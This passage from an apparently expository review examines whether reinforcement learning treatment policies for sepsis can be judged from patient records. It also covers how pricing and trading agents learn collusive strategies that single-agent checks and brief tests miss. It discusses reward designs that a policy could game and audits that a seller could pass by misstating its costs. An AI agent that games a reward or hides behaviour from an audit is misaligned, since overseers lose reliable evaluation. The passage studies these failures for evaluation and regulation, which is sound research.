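Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. They selected 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated return of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of 30%. Yet the agent recommended no treatment for one patient during a 15-hour period, even though the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of it.

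A single patient in a reproduction doesn't prove that the original system would make the same mistake. The example does weaken Jeter and colleagues' explanation that four-hour steps hide rapid falls in blood pressure, because their own agent used hourly steps. They also blame the reward, which gives no credit for restoring blood pressure, and importance sampling, which they argue keeps difficult cases from counting against the agent. But importance sampling affects only the score of a finished policy. The undertreatment more likely comes from the transition table. Doctors give the most drugs to the sickest patients, so if the 750 states don't fully separate those patients from the rest, the drugs appear to cause the deaths.

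The developers answered their reviewers in a working paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which describes the system in more detail. They maintain that the system showed how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations from intensive-care data. This is a more modest claim than saying the system had learned the optimal treatment, and the critics' evidence doesn't refute it.

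Including a policy that is almost certainly bad, such as giving no drugs, was a valuable check. A hospital can repeat it at no cost and without testing on patients, using other implausible policies such as the maximum dose for everyone. If an evaluation ranks any of these above the doctors, the hospital has little reason to trust its result for the learned policy.

### Similar scores for different treatments

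Another way to use the records is to train the same kind of agent several times with different but reasonable settings. If the policies disagree about treatment, most of them must be wrong in many cases, even if nobody knows which. Lu, Shahn and colleagues did this in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), using a deep Q-network and the records of 7,956 patients with sepsis. Their main version used hourly steps and rewarded any fall in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days.

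The researchers varied the length of the steps, whether the state included past treatment, and whether an LSTM or a GRU network summarised the patient's history. Both networks are standard, and there was no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. The table shows how often the doctors and each agent chose to give no vasopressor.

| Version of the agent | Doctors gave none | Agent gave none |
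|---|---|---|
| LSTM, hourly steps | 84% | 40% |
| GRU, hourly steps | 84% | 23% |
| LSTM, hourly steps, no treatment history | 84% | 0% |
| GRU, hourly steps, no treatment history | 84% | 1% |
| LSTM, four-hour steps | 74% | 29% |
| GRU, four-hour steps | 74% | 17% |

A plausible explanation for the effect of leaving out past treatment is that harm from fluids and vasopressors accumulates, and doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. Patients who receive more now tend to do better, partly because they had received less before. An agent without data on earlier doses can't account for this, so it recommends a vasopressor at practically every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. All three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis that they examined had left treatment history out of the state.

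When Lu and colleagues changed only the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, the share of hours for which the learned policy recommended no vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%. The policies had similar estimated values, so those estimates gave no basis for choosing between them.

The main version was also five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors for patients with mild organ dysfunction, but it rarely recommended the highest doses for the most severely ill. Lu and colleagues suspect that it hadn't properly accounted for how ill the patients were. A hospital could find this pattern by sorting the agent's recommendations by severity, without treating anyone.

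One proposed check is to look for the situations in which many versions of an agent agree, and then ask doctors and epidemiologists to examine those recommendations separately. This would narrow the search, but agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is right. If all the versions learn from records that omit the same reason for treatment, they can all make the same mistake.

### A dose paired with a later measurement

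In 2026, Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that most sepsis studies had paired doses with the wrong measurements. According to Emory University, where Tang works, researchers usually divide a patient's record into windows of equal length and pair a summary of the patient's condition over each window with the treatment given in that window. But the doctor had to choose the treatment before the window ended. The agent therefore learns as if the doctor had seen measurements that didn't yet exist, some of which the treatment itself had changed.

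The dosing example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose again that doctors always give a large dose in L and a small one in N. A patient starts in L, receives a large dose and reaches N by the end of the first window. In the second window, the patient receives a small dose and recovers. The misaligned record pairs the first dose with the state at the end of the first window, so it shows a large dose in N followed by recovery. With many patients, the records look like this:

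| State | Dose the doctors gave | Dose in the misaligned records | What follows in those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | large | small | 80% reach N, 20% die |
| N | small | large | 90% recover, 10% relapse into L |

The misaligned records reverse the doctors' practice in both states. An agent that keeps to the doses in these records would give small doses in L and large ones in N, and 344 of every 1,000 patients who start in L would die. If the hospital evaluates this policy with the same records, it will estimate 217 deaths per 1,000, the rate under the doctors' real policy. More records with the same misalignment would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

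The reversal is only partial in real records because patients' conditions often persist from one window to the next and doctors vary their doses. Even so, according to Emory, simulations by Tang and colleagues showed that policies with this error would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of states. About 80% of the sepsis papers they examined contained the error, including an earlier paper of their own. Researchers can fix it by shifting the treatments one step, so that each summary is paired with the treatment that follows it.

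In simulations based on clinical data, policies trained with the error left mortality unchanged, while correcting it reduced mortality by 8–10%. The simulated reduction is encouraging but doesn't show that a corrected policy would save real patients.

Tang and colleagues found the fault without treating anyone, which supports the view that records are enough. But they found it by working out when each number became available. The standard evaluation scores had not revealed it for years because researchers had prepared the test data in the same way as the training data. Lu and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2020 by ending a window whenever a doctor gave a treatment and moving later measurements to the next window. They remarked that this step was rare in reinforcement learning research.

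### Decisions that fall between the windows

Shifting the treatments doesn't solve every timing problem. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied 12,238 intensive-care patients who received continuous insulin. Staff typically raised the insulin rate 14 minutes after finding a patient's glucose too high, and reduced or stopped the insulin 8 minutes after finding it too low.

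Suppose glucose rises sharply at 9:10 and a nurse increases the insulin at 9:24. With one-hour windows and the corrected alignment, the agent pairs the increase with the normal readings from 8:00 to 9:00. The high reading then appears in the next state, as if it had followed the insulin. If a high reading is equally likely at any point in a window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same window 77% of the time with one-hour windows and 94% of the time with four-hour windows. Consistent with this calculation, Frost and colleagues found that more than 70% of these pairs of measurement and response appeared in the wrong order, and that wider windows worsened the problem.

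Wide time windows also hide emergencies. A dangerously low reading and a high one in the same window can average out to a normal value, and two dose changes become a single dose that the patient never received.

To see how this affects a deployed policy, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients. They trained an agent to act as a competent but imperfect clinician, deciding at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. They then trained three kinds of offline agent on its records. One copied the simulated clinician, while the other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on it. Each kind was trained on the original records, on records divided into 10-minute steps, and on records averaged over 2 or 4 hours.

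Both Q-learning methods outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the original records. Every agent that learned from four-hour averages did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the agents trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that agents trained on averaged records would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the clinician, but they only matched it or did worse. The evaluation was fairly accurate when it used the original records or the 10-minute steps.

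The researchers knew how each policy really performed, so they could compare that with the estimate from records. The agent and the evaluation both used the same altered history, so the evaluation missed the agent's mistakes. A second evaluation with a different formula might have missed them too if it had used the same averaged data.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times of the decisions. An agent can then use a semi-Markov decision process, which allows the time between decisions to vary. The target in the Q-learning update becomes

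r + γ^Δ × max Q(s′, b),

where Δ is the number of time units until the next decision and r includes the discounted rewards collected in between. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 10 minutes, the agent multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99 after 10 minutes and by 0.94 after an hour.

The simulator may exaggerate the damage. Its intervals were random, whereas real staff check a patient sooner when they are worried, and its patients had only a few measurements. The experiment covered only agents that learn without building a model of the patient. The AI Clinician builds one, so these results don't show how much its four-hour steps harmed it, but they give researchers good reason to test the step length instead of copying it from earlier work. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared step lengths on sepsis data and found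 that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall.

Shorter steps, however, leave fewer patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout their stay. If doctors and the policy agree on 90% of decisions, and each decision is independent, about 15% of patients match throughout a 72-hour stay in four-hour steps, but only about one in 2,000 match in hourly steps. The real loss would probably be smaller, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next. Even so, a hospital that records treatment in finer detail may have to rely more on a model to evaluate the policy.

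### Looking for particular dangers

Some researchers have looked for specific unsafe decisions instead of estimating a policy's overall value. In 2020, Yan Jia and colleagues examined sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Doctors normally raise or lower these drugs gradually, and sudden changes can harm patients. An agent whose only input is the patient's current condition doesn't take the previous dose into account, so its doses can jump. The toy dosing network, for example, switches from a small dose to a large one at a reading of about −0.95, so a patient whose reading moves between −0.94 and −0.96 would alternate between the two. Jia and colleagues checked a published deep reinforcement learning method for such jumps and modified it to learn a policy with smoother dosing.

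In 2022, Paul Festor, Jia and three of the AI Clinician's developers used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards in sepsis treatment. They counted how often the AI Clinician and the doctors made decisions that met these definitions. The AI Clinician did so less often than the doctors for three of the hazards, and the difference for the fourth wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage hazardous decisions and retrained the agent, which made it safer by this measure without lowering its estimated performance.

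This result is evidence against the view that the AI Clinician's decisions were generally reckless. But a hazard list covers only the dangers people thought to include, and it identifies hazardous decisions rather than deaths. A doctor may also have a good reason for a decision that looks hazardous in the records, such as withholding treatment from a patient who has refused it. The claim that making the policy safer did not reduce its performance again depends on an estimate from the same kind of records.

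Ren and Liao audited two agents, MedDT and HCT-RL, by examining how their recommended treatment changed as a patient's lactate, a sign of metabolic distress, rose. Treatment guidelines recommend continued support in such cases. MedDT lowered the vasopressor dose instead, while HCT-RL's response was consistent with the guidelines. The audit resembles a monotonicity check, but it uses patient records and doesn't cover every possible input. It can expose a policy that fits the data well but changes treatment in the wrong direction as a patient gets sicker. It would also flag a policy that had learned a real exception to the guidelines, so a doctor still has to judge the results.

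### When to start vasopressin

The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first to raise their blood pressure, and doctors may later add a second drug, vasopressin. The agent chose when to add it. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports that the learned policy started vasopressin earlier than usual, when patients were receiving less norepinephrine and had less organ failure.

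Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, review the study in detail. The study used data from more than 14,000 patients and estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.81 under the agent's policy, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.91. If 30% of patients died under usual care, this would reduce the death rate to about 26%. Murray and colleagues praise the tests on three independent datasets and the many checks of the study's assumptions, but also find several weaknesses.

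The reward was −20 for a death and 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Before discounting, 20 reductions offset the penalty for one death, so a policy could score well by lowering norepinephrine without saving lives. The OVISS researchers also tried giving every component of the reward equal weight, but that made death count for even less. Murray and colleagues recommend a test in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

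Murray and colleagues also criticise the discount factor of 0.99. The study's checks covered values from 0.90 to 0.99, all of which put great weight on distant outcomes. A high discount factor suits a goal such as survival, and in the dosing example it corrected the agent's preference for the deadlier dose. But with limited records, it can amplify noise in the estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest additional tests at 0.5 to 0.7 to separate the drug's immediate effects from its later ones, although a policy trained at those values would be a poor guide to survival.

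The simple rules that OVISS used for comparison were too easy to beat. One started vasopressin 12 hours after the onset of shock, and another waited until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues propose 6 hours and 0.25 micrograms, which are closer to current guidelines. If a rule with one of these proposed thresholds did as well as the agent, a hospital could use that rule without verifying a learned policy.

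The most serious objection is that a factor missing from the records could explain the result. Murray and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor associated with both early vasopressin and survival by a ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole result. Prompt, suitable antibiotics, which the study didn't capture, are a plausible candidate. In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs had a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. At a death rate of 30%, the OVISS estimate corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.86, a larger benefit. But the trials tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS tested when to start it, so both results could be right.

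Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care educator quoted in CHEST Physician, says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, but does show that patients do better when they start vasopressin earlier. Her first point is sound. Her second fits what she says the guidelines already recommend, but she treats an estimate from patient records as an established effect.

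### What would settle the dispute

Very few learned treatment policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran prospective human trials. The trials concerned type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. None concerned sepsis, and Murray and colleagues note that OVISS reports no prospective use.

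The sepsis studies support, within limits, the claim that patient records can reveal a wrong treatment policy. Researchers used the records to find policies that left low blood pressure untreated or recommended vasopressors at almost every step, and data that paired doses with later measurements. To find these faults, they had to inspect individual decisions, compare several versions of an agent or check when each measurement became available. The summary score did not reveal the faults and was sometimes higher because of them. According to *Position*, sepsis studies also use different scores, with some relying on weighted importance sampling and others on various doubly robust or model-based estimates.

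If patient records reveal a fault in a policy, that can be reason enough to reject it, but finding no fault doesn't show that the policy is safe. To learn how often record-based checks miss serious faults, researchers could extend the method that Frost and colleagues used. One team would generate patient records in a simulator, train a set of policies and deliberately add faults to some. A second team would receive only the records and the policies, and would judge which policies were harmful. The first team could then run every policy in the simulator and count the second team's mistakes. This would be a fair test of the checks, but only for the kinds of fault and patient that the simulator can represent.

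To test such an evaluation on real patients, evaluators would have to publish their predictions before a randomised trial. Suppose they predict that the OVISS policy will reduce deaths from 30% to 26%. A trial would need nearly 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if doctors often departed from the policy. A result close to the prediction would support the evaluation, while a clear increase in deaths would show that the evaluation had missed a dangerous fault. One trial couldn't establish how reliable such evaluations are in general, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several policies, including some predicted to be only slightly better than current care.

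OVISS is a better starting point for this than the AI Clinician because its main recommendation is a single change in timing that doctors can understand and carry out consistently. A trial could also test a fixed rule for earlier vasopressin alongside the agent. If both groups did equally well, the records would have helped identify a useful treatment, but the learned policy would have given patients no benefit beyond the fixed rule.

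## Is it enough to check one agent at a time? Evidence from pricing and trading

Unlike a patient with sepsis, a rival shop may study an agent's policy and adjust to it. If the rival also uses a learning agent, the best price for each agent depends on what the other has learned so far. Researchers disagree about whether agents that pass every check alone can still produce an outcome nobody intended when they interact. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where agents trained only to maximise their own profit have ended up charging more than the competitive price.

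Whether this is a fault depends on whose intentions count. Each firm wanted profit and got it, although it may not have wanted to attract the attention of a competition authority. Neither firm asked its agent to cooperate with the other's, and customers pay more as a result of that cooperation.

### Why undercutting may not pay

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduce the problem to two firms and two prices. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The low price, 1.47, is the competitive one, at which neither firm could gain by being the only one to change its price. The high price, 1.93, maximises the firms' combined profit.

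| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
| low | high | 0.3679 | 0.1180 |
| high | low | 0.1180 | 0.3679 |
| low | low | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |

In a single period, the low price earns more whatever the other firm does, so both firms charge it and both earn less than if both charged the high price. Both can keep charging the high price if the game repeats. Suppose each firm charges the high price if both charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. A firm that undercuts earns 0.3679 once, both firms then charge the low price for one period, and the high prices return. With a discount factor of 0.95, those two periods are worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 = 0.580 to the firm that undercut, less than the 0.658 they would have been worth if it had kept its price high.

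The threat works only if the firms care enough about the next period. If their discount factor is below about 0.265, they profit more by undercutting. A high discount factor saved patients in the dosing example, but here it makes high prices easier to sustain.

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms support with rewards and punishments of this kind. Prices can also be high because a firm has failed to notice that undercutting its rivals would be profitable. Much of the dispute is about which of these explains the high prices in the simulations.

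### Two Q-tables and fifteen prices

In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two tabular Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43, just below the competitive price, and 1.97, just above the price that maximizes joint profit. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and each agent's table has 3,375 entries. Each agent's reward is its own firm's profit in that period.

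At first the agents choose prices at random, and the share of random choices then falls steadily towards zero. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply, because each agent's environment includes a rival that is also changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked each session for convergence, and stopped it when neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

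They measured the result by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across the settings they tried for learning and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. At 85%, each firm earns about 0.320 per period, or 44% more than under competition.

To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until the agents had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. After a small forced cut, both agents then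 charged even less than the imposed price. This is consistent with punishment, and would be unlikely if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

The agents also priced roughly competitively when punishment was impossible or pointless. Without a memory of past prices, their profit gain was small. With a discount factor of 0.35 it fell to 16%, and the spacing of the prices alone could account for about 12%. Other changes to the market reduced the gain without removing it:

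| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, large random changes in demand | 70% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

### What a check on one agent would miss

Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to each agent's final policy in the setting they studied most closely. Once the rival's policy is fixed, the market is an ordinary MDP, so its exact Q-values can be found by solving a set of linear equations. In about half of the sessions, both agents were giving the best reply in the states they reached. Over all sessions, they fell short of the best achievable value by only 0.2% on average. Each agent had therefore done almost exactly what its designer asked. A limit on prices wouldn't have helped either unless the regulator already knew the competitive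 price.

A test against a new opponent could be misleading too. Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and switched off random exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the agents adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original learning time. So an inspector who briefly tested one agent from a high-priced market against an unfamiliar rival might conclude that it was fairly harmless.

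The result also doesn't depend on simultaneous pricing. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), the agents take turns, so each responds to a price the rival has already set. With few possible prices, the agents can learn to hold a high price together. As the number of possible prices grows, they more often settle into cycles in which prices keep changing but stay above the competitive level on average. Under turn-taking, a firm can't immediately withdraw the price it has posted, though pricing software usually can. Calvano and colleagues point out that this restriction may itself make coordination easier.

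An agent may not even need to see its rival's price to learn to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues gave Q-learning agents only indirect evidence of what the others were doing. With enough time, the agents still colluded, using temporary price wars that began when they observed a low price. Since weak demand can also lower the price, some of these wars punished rivals that were still colluding.

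### Traders who hold back

Financial markets pose a similar problem, because traders who know something valuable about a share lose their advantage as they trade on it. Suppose a share trades at $50 but two traders know it is worth $51, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents. If each trader maximises its own profit, taking the other's order as given, each buys about 3,333 shares. The price rises to $50.67 and each earns $1,111. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $50.50 and each earns $1,250. But either could then earn $1,406 by buying 3,750.

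Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed traders that use reinforcement learning. Yang (2025), discussing the paper, describes the setting as a repeated and generalised version of Albert Kyle's 1985 model, with Q-learning agents as the traders. Dou and colleagues find two ways the agents can sustain profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent.

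One is a price-trigger strategy, which works as a threat. The agents trade cautiously, but if the price moves further than their caution should allow, they trade aggressively for a while. In the example, a trader that buys 3,750 shares instead of 2,500 pushes the price up by an extra 12.5 cents. The other trader can detect this if uninformed investors usually move the price by 2 cents, but not if they often move it by 50 cents. Consistent with this, Dou and colleagues find the price-trigger strategy only where uninformed trading is limited and prices are not already very efficient.

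The other is a bias that the agents share because they learn in the same way. Suppose a small order always earns 1.0, while a large one earns either 4.1 or −1.9 with equal chance, depending on other investors' trades, for an average of 1.1. An agent starts with the correct estimates, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and has no later rewards to consider. If its first large order loses, its estimate for large orders drops to 0.80. It then prefers small orders and rarely places the large ones that would correct the estimate. If the first large order wins, the estimate rises to 1.40, but the agent keeps placing large orders, so later losses bring the estimate down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. When all the agents have this bias, they trade less, and the price moves less against them.

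This can happen without any agent watching or punishing another, so the bias can persist in noisy markets and in markets with efficient prices. Dou and colleagues warn that it can reduce both liquidity (how easily investors can trade without moving the price) and the information contained in prices. In the example, the price moves halfway to the share's true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

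In an August opinion piece, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper itself denies there is one. This is a fair complaint about the word, but less accurate prices affect the investors who trade at them, whatever the behavior is called. Order limits and kill switches would probably not catch the problem, because these agents' orders are too small rather than too large.

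### The case against the alarm

The most obvious difficulty is that agents can take so long to settle that most markets would change first. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, agents needed 850,000 periods. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a study of pricing with deep learning, notes that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface allowed in 2020.

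Den Boer and colleagues add that such distant profits are almost worthless under the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profits after the first 165 periods contribute less than 0.1% of the discounted total. During those first 165 periods, the agents are still choosing almost entirely at random.

This argument assumes that the discount factor reflects how a firm actually values future profit. If a period lasts two minutes, a factor of 0.95 means that the firm values profit an hour from now at about a fifth of profit now, which no real business does. Den Boer and colleagues also tested more patient agents, which discount future profit more realistically. In their two-price market, the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, even with slower exploration.

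They also object to the range of prices. Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices lie mostly above the competitive one, so two agents that choose at random earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of about 50% before they have learned anything. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price, agents choosing at random would earn 0.172 each, less than they would under competition. The range matters a great deal for the profits a firm earns while its agent is learning, but less for the final result, since the gain stayed above 60% when Calvano and colleagues extended the range down to just below cost.

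The most important criticism is that many of the high prices may be mistakes. In 1,000 sessions with two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that 41% ended with both agents following the rule described earlier, which sets low prices for one period after any mismatch. Another 2.4% ended with a harsher rule that keeps prices low permanently after a mismatch, and 3.6% with both agents always charging the low price. In the remaining 53% or so, the agents did not reach an equilibrium, so at least one could have done better with a different strategy. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, far more often than the punishing strategies can explain.

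Den Boer and colleagues also show that the forced price cut can give a false positive. Suppose agents A and B both charge the low price only after A has undercut B. If a researcher forces A to undercut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, just as they would in a punishment. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could undercut forever without being punished, and it forgoes profit by keeping its price high. In this case, repeating the test on B would expose the problem, because A would keep charging the high price.

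Calvano and colleagues' calculation of best replies is therefore their stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a price chart. Den Boer and colleagues claim only that the price pattern can't rule out the possibility that most sessions with 15 prices are mistakes. They also ask how many individual sessions show the pattern, since an average over 1,000 sessions can hide very different behaviour. Siegieda's *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) studies this problem in Klein's turn-taking market and argues that average prices and profits hide a variety of fixed prices, cycles and collusive regimes.

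### Would a firm choose this agent?

Even if two identical Q-learning agents can collude, a profit-seeking firm might not choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a method that raises the probability of prices that have earned more in the past and keeps no record of the rival's last price. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a Q-learning agent had a profit gain of 49% against another Q-learning agent but 26% against Exp3, which had a gain of 62%. A firm whose rival used Q-learning would therefore earn more by switching to Exp3.

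The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published online in June 2026 extends this argument. In the simulations, the competitors use the same algorithm, settings and set of prices, and start at the same time. The paper concludes that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. It also concludes that competition agencies don't yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where people use them to carry out an agreement or program them to collude. But rivals can also end up with the same software more innocently, by buying it from the same supplier.

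Better learning may also lower prices. A standard Q-learning agent updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which agents also updated their estimates for the other prices they could have charged, which led to competitive prices. In the 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues, tabular agents tended to collude more, while DQN and a policy-gradient method called PPO generally settled closer to the competitive price. High prices were even less likely when DQN and PPO agents competed in the same market.

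These results make it risky to generalise from tabular methods to the software firms use. They don't show that deep learning is safe, since den Boer and colleagues also list studies that report signs of collusion with more advanced methods.

### Replies to the critics

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the time problem but reply that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle. Firms can also train agents in a simulator first. What an agent learns there about one partner is of limited use with another, although the rematched pairs learned much faster the second time. In financial markets, where a period can be a fraction of a second, millions of interactions may take only hours or days.

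*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) responds to the critics with agents that learn to model other agents' behaviour directly. It reports that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome common objections to the claim that algorithms would collude in realistic settings. If so, slow learning is a weakness of simple Q-learning and may not protect customers for long. But a firm would have to choose such an agent, and collusion is harder to describe as an accident when the agent was built to predict how its rivals will react.

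A market with changing costs is a harder test, since a rival may cut its price simply because its own costs have fallen. Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends Klein's model to include this kind of uncertainty. The agents still earn more than they would under competition, and they can coordinate on a fixed price or a cycle as long as the uncertainty isn't too large. As it grows, price wars become the only pattern left. These results give some support to both sides, because profits stay high but stable cooperation, which most people picture when they hear "collusion", becomes harder to achieve.

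Whether a high price is a strategy or a mistake matters to a regulator, though it makes little difference to customers. A mistake may disappear when one firm installs a better agent, but if the high price is a well-supported strategy, a firm that tries this would end up worse off.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its industry, which is impossible with human managers. The test would have to include the rivals' actual algorithms, force each firm in turn to cut its price, and calculate best replies where the Q-tables are small enough. For large neural networks, investigators may only be able to search for profitable deviations.

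Another proposal avoids opening the algorithm. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe a statistical audit of the data that a seller collects while setting prices. It is based on regret. In its simplest form, regret is

(total profit from the best single price in hindsight) − (profit actually earned),

where the rivals' recorded prices stay as they were.

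Suppose both firms in the two-price market charge the high price for 100 periods. Each earns 33.75. Against the same rival prices, the low price would have earned 36.79, so each firm's regret is 3.04. If both had charged the low price, switching to the high one would have reduced profit, and regret would be zero. By design, the calculation ignores how the rival would have punished a price cut. A colluding seller gives up an immediate gain for the sake of later cooperation, and the audit detects that forgone gain.

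The audit uses a stricter version called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more on those occasions. The auditor has to estimate those hypothetical earnings by off-policy evaluation, which works only if the seller has varied its prices enough.

The auditor may not know the seller's costs either, so the audit tests whether some plausible cost would make the seller's regret low. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge in a 2025 refinement that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs than it does. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a seller with a true cost of 1 would have to claim a cost of about 1.53 to make a price of 1.93 look like the best reply to a rival charging the same. An auditor could compare that claim with the seller's invoices.

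Passing the audit is therefore statistical evidence that the seller, at a plausible cost and given its rivals' prices, could not have earned much more by changing its own prices. It doesn't prove that the market is competitive, that the stated cost is true or that an agent still learning will behave the same way next month. But if both sellers in the two-price market pass at their true costs, they must be charging the low price nearly all the time, because the low price always earns more in a single period.

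The audit also doesn't need to determine whether a seller's high price is a strategy or a mistake. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid punishment has regret, and so does one that has never discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Either can reduce its regret by using a better algorithm, and methods such as Exp3 have a proven upper limit on the simpler kind of regret, whatever the rival does. The audit examines one seller at a time, but it uses data from the market where that seller actually competes, which a test of the agent alone can't provide. The same approach could apply to the two traders who each bought 2,500 shares, since each gave up $156 by not buying more, but the auditor would need a reliable estimate of how orders move the price.

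### Petrol stations and court cases

Pricing software is common, but firms rarely disclose how it works. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. Many of those programs probably followed fixed rules.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted algorithmic pricing. This pattern is consistent with the algorithms weakening competition and is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone. But the researchers had to use sudden changes in pricing to infer which stations had adopted the software, and they couldn't see whether it learned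 or punished price cuts.

Well-known court cases are less helpful, because they concern agreements between people or software from a shared supplier. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors, using algorithms to carry out the agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from the same company. Neither case decided whether independent agents that learn to keep prices high would break the law.

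A marketplace could collect better evidence by paying for brief discounts on randomly chosen products and recording how rival sellers' software responds. Because the discounts would be random, changes in costs or demand couldn't explain the response. Competitive sellers also match price cuts, so a match alone wouldn't show collusion. Researchers would need to look for cuts that cost the rival money in the short run and ended when the discount did, and then check the sellers' regret.

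Simulations could settle the narrower question of whether learned collusion needs identical agents. Researchers could ask several teams to build the most profitable pricing agent they can, without telling them about one another's methods, and count every firm's profit from the first day. If prices still ended up well above the competitive level, the sceptics' objections about synchronisation and slow learning would be much weaker. If prices rose that high only when firms used copies of the same agent, competition authorities would have good reason to concentrate on suppliers that sell one agent to many competitors.

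## Do the checks hold against an attacker? Evidence from network defence

An intruder on a computer network looks for flaws and can keep trying until an attack works, whereas a rival shop changes its prices to earn more and may never look for flaws in another shop's software. Researchers who train agents to defend networks can test them in a simulator against thousands of attacks, which would be too dangerous on a real network. Sceptics object that these tests cover only the attackers somebody thought to program, and that a real intruder will look for the cases the tests left out.

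### Thirteen computers and two scripted attackers

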